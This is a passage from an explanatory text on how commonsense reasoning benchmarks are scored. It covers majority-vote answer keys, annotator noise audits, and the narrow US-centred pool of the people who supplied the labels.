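A fixed answer key makes models comparable because they all answer the same questions. The score is easy to compute and understand, and researchers can test a new model without recruiting participants. The alternatives require much more human input. Using Palta and colleagues' method to rate every option in CommonsenseQA would take about 300,000 ratings, and they acknowledge that the method is too expensive for whole datasets. Nguyen and colleagues' approach requires a survey for every group of interest.

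The two approaches are also closer than they look, because both Nguyen and colleagues' reference and SocialIQA's right answers come from majority votes. Nguyen and colleagues add more voters, a question about what others think, and a record of how divided people were.

People can agree closely on simple questions. Workers on CIKQA mostly agreed on whether the supplied facts were sufficient. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* asks about situations such as a camping trip. Its annotators rated how well each answer fitted its question, and the correlation between their ratings was above 0.9.

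High agreement of this kind can still leave room for error. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) examined the same test with six annotators, measuring how much the annotators' average answers differed and how much they disagreed on particular questions. This noise changed the estimated score of a human test-taker by almost 10% in some cases.

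Both results can be true, because a correlation is high when people agree on the easy options. People can all agree that putting up a small tent does not take nine days and still differ on whether an hour is reasonable. The audit also covered ComVE, a test of whether sentences such as "He drinks apple" make sense. For that test, 244 online workers supplied 10,000 new labels, and noise changed ChatGPT's estimated score by more than 4%. Gaps of a few points between models on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA deserve the same caution, although the exact percentages do not apply to those benchmarks.

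A fixed answer key is therefore good enough to show that one model is much better than another, but it is a poor basis for ranking models near the human score, where disputed questions make up most of the remaining errors. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the full spread of people's answers instead of only the majority's. A test could then give less weight to questions on which people split evenly than to those on which nearly everyone agrees.

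### Whose common sense the graphs record

The checks on these answer keys, like the graphs, draw on limited groups of people. ConceptNet's everyday facts came largely from volunteers on one website, and ATOMIC's came from crowd workers. Palta and colleagues' raters all lived in the United States, and nearly all of Nguyen and colleagues' participants did too. Nguyen and colleagues' participants were 44 years old on average, and 80.5% were white.

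Agreement between the answer key and American adults who do online tasks is good evidence that the answers hold for that group. It is weaker evidence for other countries, because what people expect at a wedding, a meal or a job interview varies between cultures. A model that gave an answer normal in another country could lose points on SocialIQA without lacking common sense. This problem is probably smaller for CommonsenseQA, because physical facts about balls or rivers should vary less.

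Facts can also go out of date. One of the ConceptNet statements that people rated says that going online starts with switching on a computer, which is no longer true of people who use a phone. Researchers can update Nguyen and colleagues' score for such changes by surveying people again, and they can use any group as the reference. Nguyen and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-4o, which ranked below two-thirds of their participants, might rank differently among American college students.
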